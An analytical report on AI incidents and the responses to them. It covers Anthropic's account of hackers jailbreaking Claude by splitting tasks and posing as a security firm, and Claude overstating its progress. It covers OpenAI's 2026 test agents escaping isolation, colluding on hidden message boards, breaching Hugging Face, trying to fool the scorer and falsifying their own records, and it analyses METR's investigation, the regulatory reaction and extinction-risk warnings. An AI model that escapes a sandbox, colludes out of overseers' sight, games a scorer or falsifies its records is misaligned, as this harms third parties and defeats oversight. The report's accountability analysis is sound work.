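Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a blog post summarising a longer report. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts and notifying victims. The hackers split their attack into small tasks that looked harmless, and told Claude it worked for a security company and was testing defences. Anthropic estimated AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human involvement.

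Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on social media the same day that "this is going to destroy us" unless AI regulation became a national priority "tomorrow", Common Dreams reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to this kind of reaction. He accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

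LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta was the best-known American publisher of open models. His charge is also hard to test. California state senator Scott Wiener pointed out that Anthropic, unlike much of the industry, was not pushing for a federal ban on state AI rules. That fits LeCun's theory, but a company sincerely worried about AI would behave the same way.

Security researchers had a more useful complaint, that Anthropic had not published any indicators of compromise. These are the digital traces that identify a particular attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. A good report on a break-in usually includes them so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same traces. The computer scientist Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that, without these traces, defenders could not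 find out whether the same hackers had attacked them too.

CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* collected reactions to Anthropic's report. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont found nothing in the report that defenders could use, and thought existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but could not tell which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable Claude's work had been. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the whole thing a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

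Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. It did not want to give them to the public. This is a good answer for organisations with such agreements, but it does not help a small company without one or an outside researcher who wants to check the story. It also leaves most of Easterly's questions unanswered. Publishing how often Claude failed would not have helped imitators, though publishing the hackers' prompts might have.

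Klein's account was also more modest than the blog post's. He told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, that building it was the hardest part, and that a person reviewed Claude's findings before it moved on to the next stage. He thought the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. That is close to what the 80–90% figure implies. If AI does a share *a* of the work and people do the rest at their usual speed, each person can do 1 / (1 − *a*) times as much as before, which is 5 times as much at 80% and 10 times at 90%. A tool that lets one hacker do the work of five or ten is alarming, but Claude did not attack thirty organisations by itself.

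The blog post also mistakenly made the attack sound far faster than it was. Anthropic originally wrote that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". Murphy may have read the post before the correction.

Two weeks later, three Republican chairmen from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei asking him to testify. Their letter reflects a much more careful reading than Murphy's post. They repeated the 80–90% estimate, but also mentioned that people had made the strategic decisions and that Claude had overstated its progress and invented credentials. They did not mention the missing evidence, although security researchers had been complaining about it since the day after publication. Their only sources were Anthropic's report and one article in The Wall Street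 Journal. The chairmen evidently understood the report and seem to have trusted it completely.

Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, to the hearing on December 17. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired it, said that "if we don't get this right, we're screwed" (IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*). So the alarm extended beyond Democrats who already wanted regulation.

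### How OpenAI's account changed

The Hugging Face break-in began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents must break into practice software and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents found ways around both restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board, and got into Hugging Face's systems using login details that people had accidentally exposed online.

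The public learned this in stages over about two months.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI | The agent was OpenAI's, and had escaped from a test with reduced safeguards |
| July 28 | OpenAI | One of the models was a research prototype never meant for release; the agents had also used four accounts on other services |
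| August 5 | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had used unapproved message boards since May and had also broken into OpenAI's own systems |
| August 26 | OpenAI | Staff had seen warning signs in late May |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | About 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack |
| September | News reports | Agents had used public websites to coordinate |

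In its first post, OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary, and it was right not to wait for complete ones. But some of the wording made the company look better than the later evidence did. OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Hugging Face had detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, as KQED reported. Suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems set off an alarm on July 19, and its staff made the connection the next day. OpenAI's sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that the company had caught its agents during the break-in.

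The account of the warning signs changed more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that one of the company's teams had seen an agent using both a message board and prohibited internet access in late May. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it did not know the significance of that sighting. They repaired the affected server, incidentally wiping the message board, and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents had a new message board two days later.

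The August documents also gave the first full account of the damage. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and taken complete control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

Hugging Face also had to revise its account. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the company had quietly changed its blog post to make clear that the agents had taken over an unprotected program that a customer was running on Modal's cloud, and had not hacked Modal itself.

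Most of the official reaction came before the August reports. State attorneys general, House Democrats and one state investigator had written to OpenAI by August 24, two days before anyone outside the company could read a full account. The version of events they relied on left out the May sighting, the best evidence for their case.

### METR's investigation

In late July, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents and to let outsiders investigate the worst of them, or at least review the investigation (The Decoder). It reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI, reading the message board and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data.

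METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) deals mainly with why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI first explained that the agents were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test, but METR found that many of them could already produce the flags. Within four hours, agents had worked out a way to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers.

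This difference matters to evaluators because a stolen answer key ruins only one test, while agents that try to deceive the scorer and alter the records of their own behaviour could make any test unreliable. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the records, or about 7%. The ones it saw were small, obvious attempts, but it could not rule out having missed better ones. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

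The evidence for these motives is the agents' written reasoning, which may not show what really drives a model's behaviour. Another of OpenAI's findings supports METR's account without relying on that reasoning. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which were impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task:

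(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is what one would expect if agents turned to cheating when they could not succeed honestly.

METR also could not run new experiments on the model that did most of the attacking, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Three people could not read all the text themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR itself called "often-unreliable". They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out roughly 5% of the attack.

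OpenAI had limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. One, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out most of what legislators and prosecutors wanted to know: whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the agents had got into its systems, how well the company had investigated, and whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern.

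### Who was responsible?

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, acted first, telling OpenAI in early August to preserve everything connected with the break-in (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). Bird thought the company had "so badly managed a security test" that its AI attacked another business, according to a press release from her office.

Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". That overstates the case, since OpenAI had isolated the agents, though badly. OpenAI was more precise two days later, when it admitted that it had not run its AI monitors on the tests that led to the break-in. It already used these monitors to check its models' written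 reasoning in much of its training and internal coding work.

On August 10, a group of 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui also asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents during tests and whether the agents had evaded its controls (Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). They cited a Reuters report, rather than anything OpenAI had published, that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests. In a separate letter, 22 members asked Anthropic what safety measures it had introduced since similar incidents of its own.

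The Senate letters came around September 9, the same week that posts by Anthropic staff about human extinction spread on X. Rozen reports that Josh Hawley wanted more details of the July break-in, while Richard Blumenthal asked about reports that agents had used public websites to communicate. Blumenthal's question was outside what METR had been free to investigate.

OpenAI answered one of these questions in August, when it wrote that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is only moderately reassuring, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they were partly built to detect behaviour it already knew about. It is unknown how well they would catch a different kind of attack.

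### Trahan and the honor system

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drew a broader conclusion from Anthropic's incidents than from any detail of OpenAI's. On July 30 Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, which it began doing because of OpenAI's disclosure. The models had used simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and Anthropic suggested that a clearer prompt might have prevented some of the trouble.

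Trahan wrote on X the same day, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system." CFO Dive reports that she called for hearings and for Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, which she had helped introduce the week before. The bill would require companies to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department and let the department restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". By early December no such bill had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

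Anthropic looked for problems and made its findings public, as a defender of voluntary disclosure could point out, but it looked only after a competitor's agents had attacked another company. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the three organisations might have waited much longer to learn what had happened to them. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed a similar incident in the following weeks. It is encouraging that one disclosure prompted others, but this also suggests that nobody had been looking very hard before.

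Three organisations in 141,000 runs is about one per 47,000, and that rate applies only to tests in which Anthropic had asked its models to hack something. It can't be used to compare Anthropic with other companies, because a company that reviewed no runs would have had nothing to report.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Foreseeability matters because courts generally hold people responsible for careless harm only if a reasonable person in their position could have expected it.

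OpenAI has called the break-in "unprecedented" and a "warning shot" for the world, which implies that it revealed something new. The company has a fair argument, because the agents used several previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand.

However, California does not need to show that OpenAI could have predicted those particular flaws. The second escape was much less surprising than the first, which was arguably a surprise, and the company's August account contains much of the evidence a prosecutor would want. OpenAI staff had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in May, and the company restarted the tests in July after agents had already caused an outage. OpenAI also wrote that some of the early signs "should have triggered an earlier response".

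### What the independent account changed

METR's most widely repeated finding was the number of agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the incident was much larger than people had believed, with 700 attackers "instead of one or two agents". The correction was useful because Hugging Face had referred to a single agent and OpenAI had given no number.

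OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that took part were at most a few percent of the total. But among the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The second figure covers only agents that had already spent time on the board, but it is probably more worrying for evaluators because it suggests that most agents will go along with a group once they find it. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the others.

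METR's explanation of the agents' motive was harder to fit into a headline and had less effect, even on OpenAI. In its August post, OpenAI still described looking up solutions online as "a primary driver" of the incident, though it also acknowledged that most of the agents already had the right flag and kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. The two accounts are close, but readers who saw only OpenAI's summary might think the agents were mainly after the answers.

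Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and drew on METR's work for its own report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. If OpenAI had accidentally left something important out of the data, both reports could be wrong in the same way.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text. It allowed the investigators to quote the agents' reasoning directly only thirty times, so they had to paraphrase the rest. To protect itself, METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report said so. A reader who trusts METR can rely on this statement, since METR would risk its reputation if it were false.

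The most revealing passage about METR's independence is a footnote in which the investigators admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. It was honest of them to disclose this, but the report's tone is not a good guide to how bad things were. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had this worry.

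### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn, both companies made longer-lasting arrangements to bring in outsiders before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic described its arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The table compares these arrangements with METR's August investigation.

| Arrangement | Who gets in | What they can examine | Limits on publication |
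|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Two people from METR and one from Redwood | Seven questions about one incident | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| Anthropic, from October | Six METR staff | Access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| OpenAI, from November | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | An agreed scope for each organisation | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

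Anthropic's terms look better on paper, at least for METR. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has brought in more organisations, so what the public hears is less likely to depend on what one group overlooks. But an agreed scope can exclude the most important question, as it did in August.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is in one respect, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, whereas METR is there by invitation. But METR can publish its findings, an advantage over American bank examiners, who generally have to keep theirs confidential.

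An embedded evaluator might well have changed what happened in May. One team at OpenAI had seen something strange, but the people responsible for security did not understand what it meant. Someone whose whole job was to look for such behaviour would have had a better chance of recognising it. But the evaluator would have needed access to training runs, and someone at OpenAI would have had to be willing to stop them.

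### Do lawsuits make companies less candid?

If a state sues a company that published an honest account of its mistakes, other companies may decide to say less. Within two weeks of OpenAI's first disclosure, the attorneys general told it to keep its records, and other companies will have noticed. A researcher told Scientific American that some companies might have been less forthcoming than OpenAI and Hugging Face were.

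The events of 2026 give this argument only limited support. OpenAI published its most damaging admissions on August 26, after the attorneys general had written to it and Alabama had issued its subpoena, and it announced its embedded evaluators at about the time California sued. But OpenAI had little chance of keeping the break-in secret, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it. Anthropic had more choice, so its disclosure is better evidence of candour, although it came on July 30, a few days before the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, when the legal risk was less obvious. The number of incidents that companies have kept quiet about is unknown.

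Supporters of mandatory reporting reply that a company should not have this choice in the first place. A simple calculation shows why a legal duty might not be enough. Suppose a company finds a problem that would cost it *L* in lawsuits if it came out. If the company stays silent, there is a probability *p* that the truth emerges anyway, and it then pays *L* plus a penalty *K* for hiding it. A company that cares only about money will disclose if

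*L* < *p* × (*L* + *K*)

With *L* at $100 million and *K* at $900 million, disclosure is cheaper than silence whenever *p* is above 10%. When a victim has already noticed the attack, *p* is close to 100% and the company will disclose even without a reporting law. But *p* might be only 2% for something that one team saw during training. Silence then has an expected cost of $20 million, compared with $100 million for disclosure. The penalty would have to be about $4.9 billion for disclosure to cost no more than silence. If embedded evaluators raised *p* to 30%, a penalty of about $233 million would be enough.

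In real companies, employees may also insist on disclosure or leak the story out of conscience. Still, the calculation suggests that reporting laws and outside evaluators work much better together than separately. It also shows that a company can escape both by not looking for incidents. A duty to report incidents would not have revealed Anthropic's three break-ins until Anthropic reviewed its test runs, so a good law would also require such reviews.

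It is also hard to decide what companies must report. A rule about "critical" incidents would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face. It might not have covered an agent leaving a note for other agents in May, when nobody had been harmed, although reporting that note could have prevented what followed. Aviation deals with near misses by making it safer to admit them. American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

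Congress has used the same idea in cybersecurity. At the December 2025 hearing on the espionage campaign, Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, asked for a ten-year extension of a 2015 law that protects companies from liability for sharing information about threats (House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026)). Under that law, a company can still be liable for its own carelessness.

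After a plane crash, American courts may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence in a suit for damages, though they may use its investigators' factual findings. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, California could still have sued OpenAI over the break-in, but it would have had to prove what the company knew in May from internal records and witnesses, without relying on OpenAI's published admission that it should have acted sooner.

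## Posts on X: the September 2026 extinction warnings

A disclosure in September 2026 reached far more people than an incident report does, and it concerned something that might happen rather than something that already had. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague who was staying at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

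### What the two researchers wrote

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself. He said the people building it "earnestly believe" that it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him denying that this was marketing and saying that executives who sounded sensible in the press were frightened in private.

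His argument was narrower than most headlines. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he considered the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure it was under, not fake, because researchers who saw the danger carried on for fear that a competitor would move faster. The day after he resigned, he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected racing to force companies to cut corners. That is hard to reconcile with "neither company is acting responsibly", unless he meant that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. Someone who read only the post could easily have thought he had witnessed such compromises.

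Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, so his reply carried more authority. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and gave his personal estimate. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. In a follow-up post, he wrote that the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about AI that builds a smarter version of itself, which he thought was approaching faster than expected.

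*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Hubinger reviewed, called the risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". Hubinger's 10% mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so the two estimates are consistent.

### Which parts survived

The estimate spread more easily than the caveat. Ali (2026), a journalist, summarised the exchange on Substack about four hours after Coxon's post and included the estimate and the missing plan. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) ended its quotation from Hubinger just before he defended Anthropic. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) did not mention the follow-up post, which had been up for well over a day. Rozen's Reuters report on the reaction in Congress included neither the estimate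 nor the caveat. Sky News, by contrast, mentioned the low risk in its second sentence.

CNN's report, *'Gambling with our lives'*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, covered all four parts but reversed the most important one, stating that Hubinger put the chance at "under 10%".

| Report | More than 10% | Anthropic is trying its best | No plan for superintelligence | Low risk from present models |
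|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Axios | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Next Web | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SiliconANGLE | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lichtenberg | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sky News | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gold and colleagues | Reversed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rozen | No | No | No | No |

People probably missed the caveat because Hubinger put it in a separate follow-up post, so anyone who shared his reply shared it without the caveat. Anthropic's press office evidently wanted people to see the follow-up, since it pointed CNN there when asked for comment.

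Some reports also blurred the dates. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Axios combined them into a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", so readers could have inferred a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which neither man had claimed. The Week's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) overstated this possibility by describing a race "accelerating towards human extinction". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) understated the warnings with "a non-zero chance", which could mean one in ten or one in a billion.

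### Five readings of the same posts

| Reading | Who held it | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| A safety alarm | Senator Ted Cruz; British politicians | Governments should act |
| A familiar estimate | Geoffrey Hinton and many lab researchers | About 10% is reasonable, given how little anyone knows |
| Marketing | Critics of Anthropic's planned share sale | Fear makes the product look powerful |
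| An implausible claim | The AI researcher Gary Marcus | AI can do serious harm but not kill everyone |
| A "doom loop" | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer | Markets and cooperation can limit the harm |

Rozen reports that the alarm drew in lawmakers who are rarely forceful in debates about AI. Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Nathaniel Moran, who had heard Jack Clark testify about blackmail the year before, wrote that Congress could not ignore the realities of AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking for an international treaty. Sky News reported that he cited Hubinger's comments.

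Many researchers were surprised mainly that other people were surprised. People in the field had for years been sharing their own estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists some of them: 10–20% from Hinton, a Nobel laureate, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Dario Amodei. But Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, backed the warning by writing that "most people could die" if companies built superintelligence without better alignment. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported his statement under a headline about extinction.

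The marketing theory does not explain Coxon's warning well, though it was appealing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion. Coxon left two months before he would have owned any Anthropic stock, and he still has shares in OpenAI. The warning also drew a response that a company looking for publicity would not have wanted. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, David Sacks, who had called the blackmail test irresponsible, demanded that Anthropic pause the sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

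The investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic sincerely believed in the risk, it should disclose it in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its S-1 in early November to say that it might "imminently" reach its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. This is close to what worried Hubinger, though it concerns speed and not extinction. Disclosure is also limited evidence of sincere belief, because companies list remote risks in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so omitting the risk would have been more informative than including it.

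Coxon's lost equity is a reason to trust his motives, but it does not show that he is right. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Coxon was sincere but considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. Lambert finds people at the leading labs, especially Anthropic, out of touch and full of "religious energy". If he is right, they may share the same mistakes, and agreement from a dozen of Coxon's colleagues is much weaker evidence than agreement from a dozen independent experts would be.

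Marcus knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all humans, but he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously enough to call for a boycott of both companies' consumer products. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was angrier still, although he doesn't believe that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent on its own. He argues that the danger comes from one narrow type of agent, with hacking tools, few safeguards and days to run without supervision. In his view, the companies could stop building these and lose almost nothing. That seems optimistic, since many customers want agents that can work unsupervised for long periods. Both he and Marcus reject the 10% figure entirely, yet they want stronger action than many who accept it.

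Michael described Coxon's post as a collection of existing fears in "one well-written tweet". He may be right, but he had reasons to discount anything from Anthropic. His department was in court with the company and had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere.

Readers without a professional interest often wanted to know what they were supposed to do. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) describes a friend, an arts reporter, asking her that question. Forlini thought Coxon had given the public and regulators nothing to act on, such as an email, a project to stop or a law to pass. The journalist Ian Krietzberg agreed that Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed no private information. A commenter at Zeteo asked, "Where's the specifics?" A commenter on Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance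 AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) considered the subject a distraction from rising power and water bills.

### What 10% means inside and outside a lab

Axios compares Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, but inside an AI lab, Axios says, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

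Engineers can estimate the risk of flying from millions of past flights. No such record exists for superintelligence, so Hubinger's number expresses how strongly he believes something. Suppose a researcher gives 20% weight to a theory on which catastrophe has a 50% chance, and 80% weight to a theory on which it is practically impossible. The overall estimate is then

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 10%

Good evidence for either theory could move this estimate to nearly 50% or nearly zero. By contrast, if someone knows that a ten-sided die is fair, nothing else they learn before the roll would change the one-in-ten chance of rolling a one.

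This difference doesn't make the estimate less alarming. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million, whether the 10% comes from a measurement or a hunch. People who heard Hubinger and concluded that the work should stop had not misunderstood him.

The sharper disagreement is over what to compare the number with. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk is 12% if a careful lab stays in the race, 15% if it drops out while the others continue, and close to zero if everyone stops. A researcher at that lab compares 12% with 15% and keeps working there, while a member of the public compares 12% with zero and wonders why anyone is allowed to continue. Both are reasoning correctly about the choices they have in mind. A government might be able to make everyone stop, at least within its own borders, so the comparison with zero is often more relevant for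 legislators.

### Earlier warnings that reached fewer people

Coxon's post passed 100 million views in about a day and 150 million in two. Lichtenberg contrasts this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about a million in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. In July 2026, staff at the leading labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Clark put the number at about 1,337, and CNN at nearly 1,400. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* describes a warning Clark gave in an Oxford lecture in May.

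| Warning | Views on X | Main message | Senior serving staff in support | After the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | OpenAI put products before safety | No | No |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | The world is in peril from several crises | No | No |
| Clark's lecture, May 2026 | No comparable count | AI might kill everyone | Clark himself | No |
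| Open letter, July 2026 | No comparable count | Governments should help to pace AI | Yes | Yes |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Over 150 million | AI could kill everyone by about 2030 | Yes | Yes |

Leike's post complained about his employer's priorities, an important difference from Coxon's, though Lichtenberg calls the two posts "nearly identical". Sharma wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons", according to Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns, Cites Existential Threat*. Coxon's message was much simpler and more frightening, which alone might explain part of the gap.

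Coxon's post reached more people than Sharma's letter, although it got fewer reposts per view. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) includes a copy of Coxon's post showing 87,500 reposts and 70 million views, or 1.25 reposts per thousand views. Sharma's letter had about 5,000 reposts, or 5 per thousand views, roughly four times Coxon's rate. Coxon's extra reach must therefore have come partly from somewhere else, such as X's algorithm, accounts with huge followings or links from the news. Posts that spread beyond an interested audience probably also get fewer reposts per view.

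### Why this one spread

Posting on X does not explain why Coxon did better than Leike and Sharma, because they used it too. X can still carry a few sentences to millions of people within hours, which a lecture in Oxford cannot.

CNN reports that Coxon's post gained attention after Hubinger replied. Hopkins, who writes a political newsletter, thought the reply was the real story because Coxon's "boss" had agreed with him, though Hubinger leads a different team from the one Coxon worked on. Hourly view counts could show whether the post began to spread faster after the reply. But Ali's summary shows that Hubinger replied within about four hours, so even with those counts it would be difficult to separate the reply's effect from that of the post itself.

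The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that summer had made uncontrolled AI easier to picture. But the July letter also came after OpenAI's break-in, and it drew much less attention than the September posts.

**Anger about data centres.** Several trackers found that most Americans came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already dislike an industry may be quicker to believe the worst of it. But the same anger can also lead people to dismiss talk of extinction, as the Slashdot commenter did.

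Lichtenberg takes the term **availability cascade** from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. It means a self-reinforcing process in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it to others. The claim may be true or false.

A related model, the information cascade, shows how a crowd can become very large without knowing very much. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be true or false, and people decide one after another whether to believe it. Each has a private hunch that is right two times in three, and can see what everyone before them decided. If the first two people believe the warning, the third should believe it even with a hunch against it, because two hunches outweigh one. The same is true of everybody afterwards. A million people may then agree on the strength of two hunches, and the chance that both were wrong is

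(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

This model may describe people on X who knew little about AI, but it fits the lab employees less well. Zeteo listed eight other current and former lab staff who spoke up within 72 hours. They seemed to Zeteo's writers to have been holding back their views. Hundreds of their colleagues had signed the July letter. Those who spoke up probably just found it easier to say in public what they already thought, rather than copying Coxon's belief.

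Lambert also points to ordinary media work. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert doubts that anyone involved expected the result.

One case is not enough to separate these explanations, because all of them were present at once. Five warnings are also too few, because each differs from the others in several ways. Luck may also have played a large part. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands, and divided most of them into eight groups that could see only their own group's download counts. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another. Researchers cannot repeat Coxon's resignation post in this way, but they could collect several hundred posts by lab staff and compare how far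 they spread before and after a senior colleague replied. That would measure only whether people noticed the posts, and polls are better evidence of what people came to believe.

### What followed by December 2026

Members of Congress reacted within two days, though much of what they did was already under way. Lori Trahan cited the resignation in support of her existing bill, the FRONTIER Act. Cruz pointed to a bill he was preparing with the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. The letters that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sent to OpenAI that week asked about the break-in rather than extinction, since Coxon had given them nothing specific to ask about.

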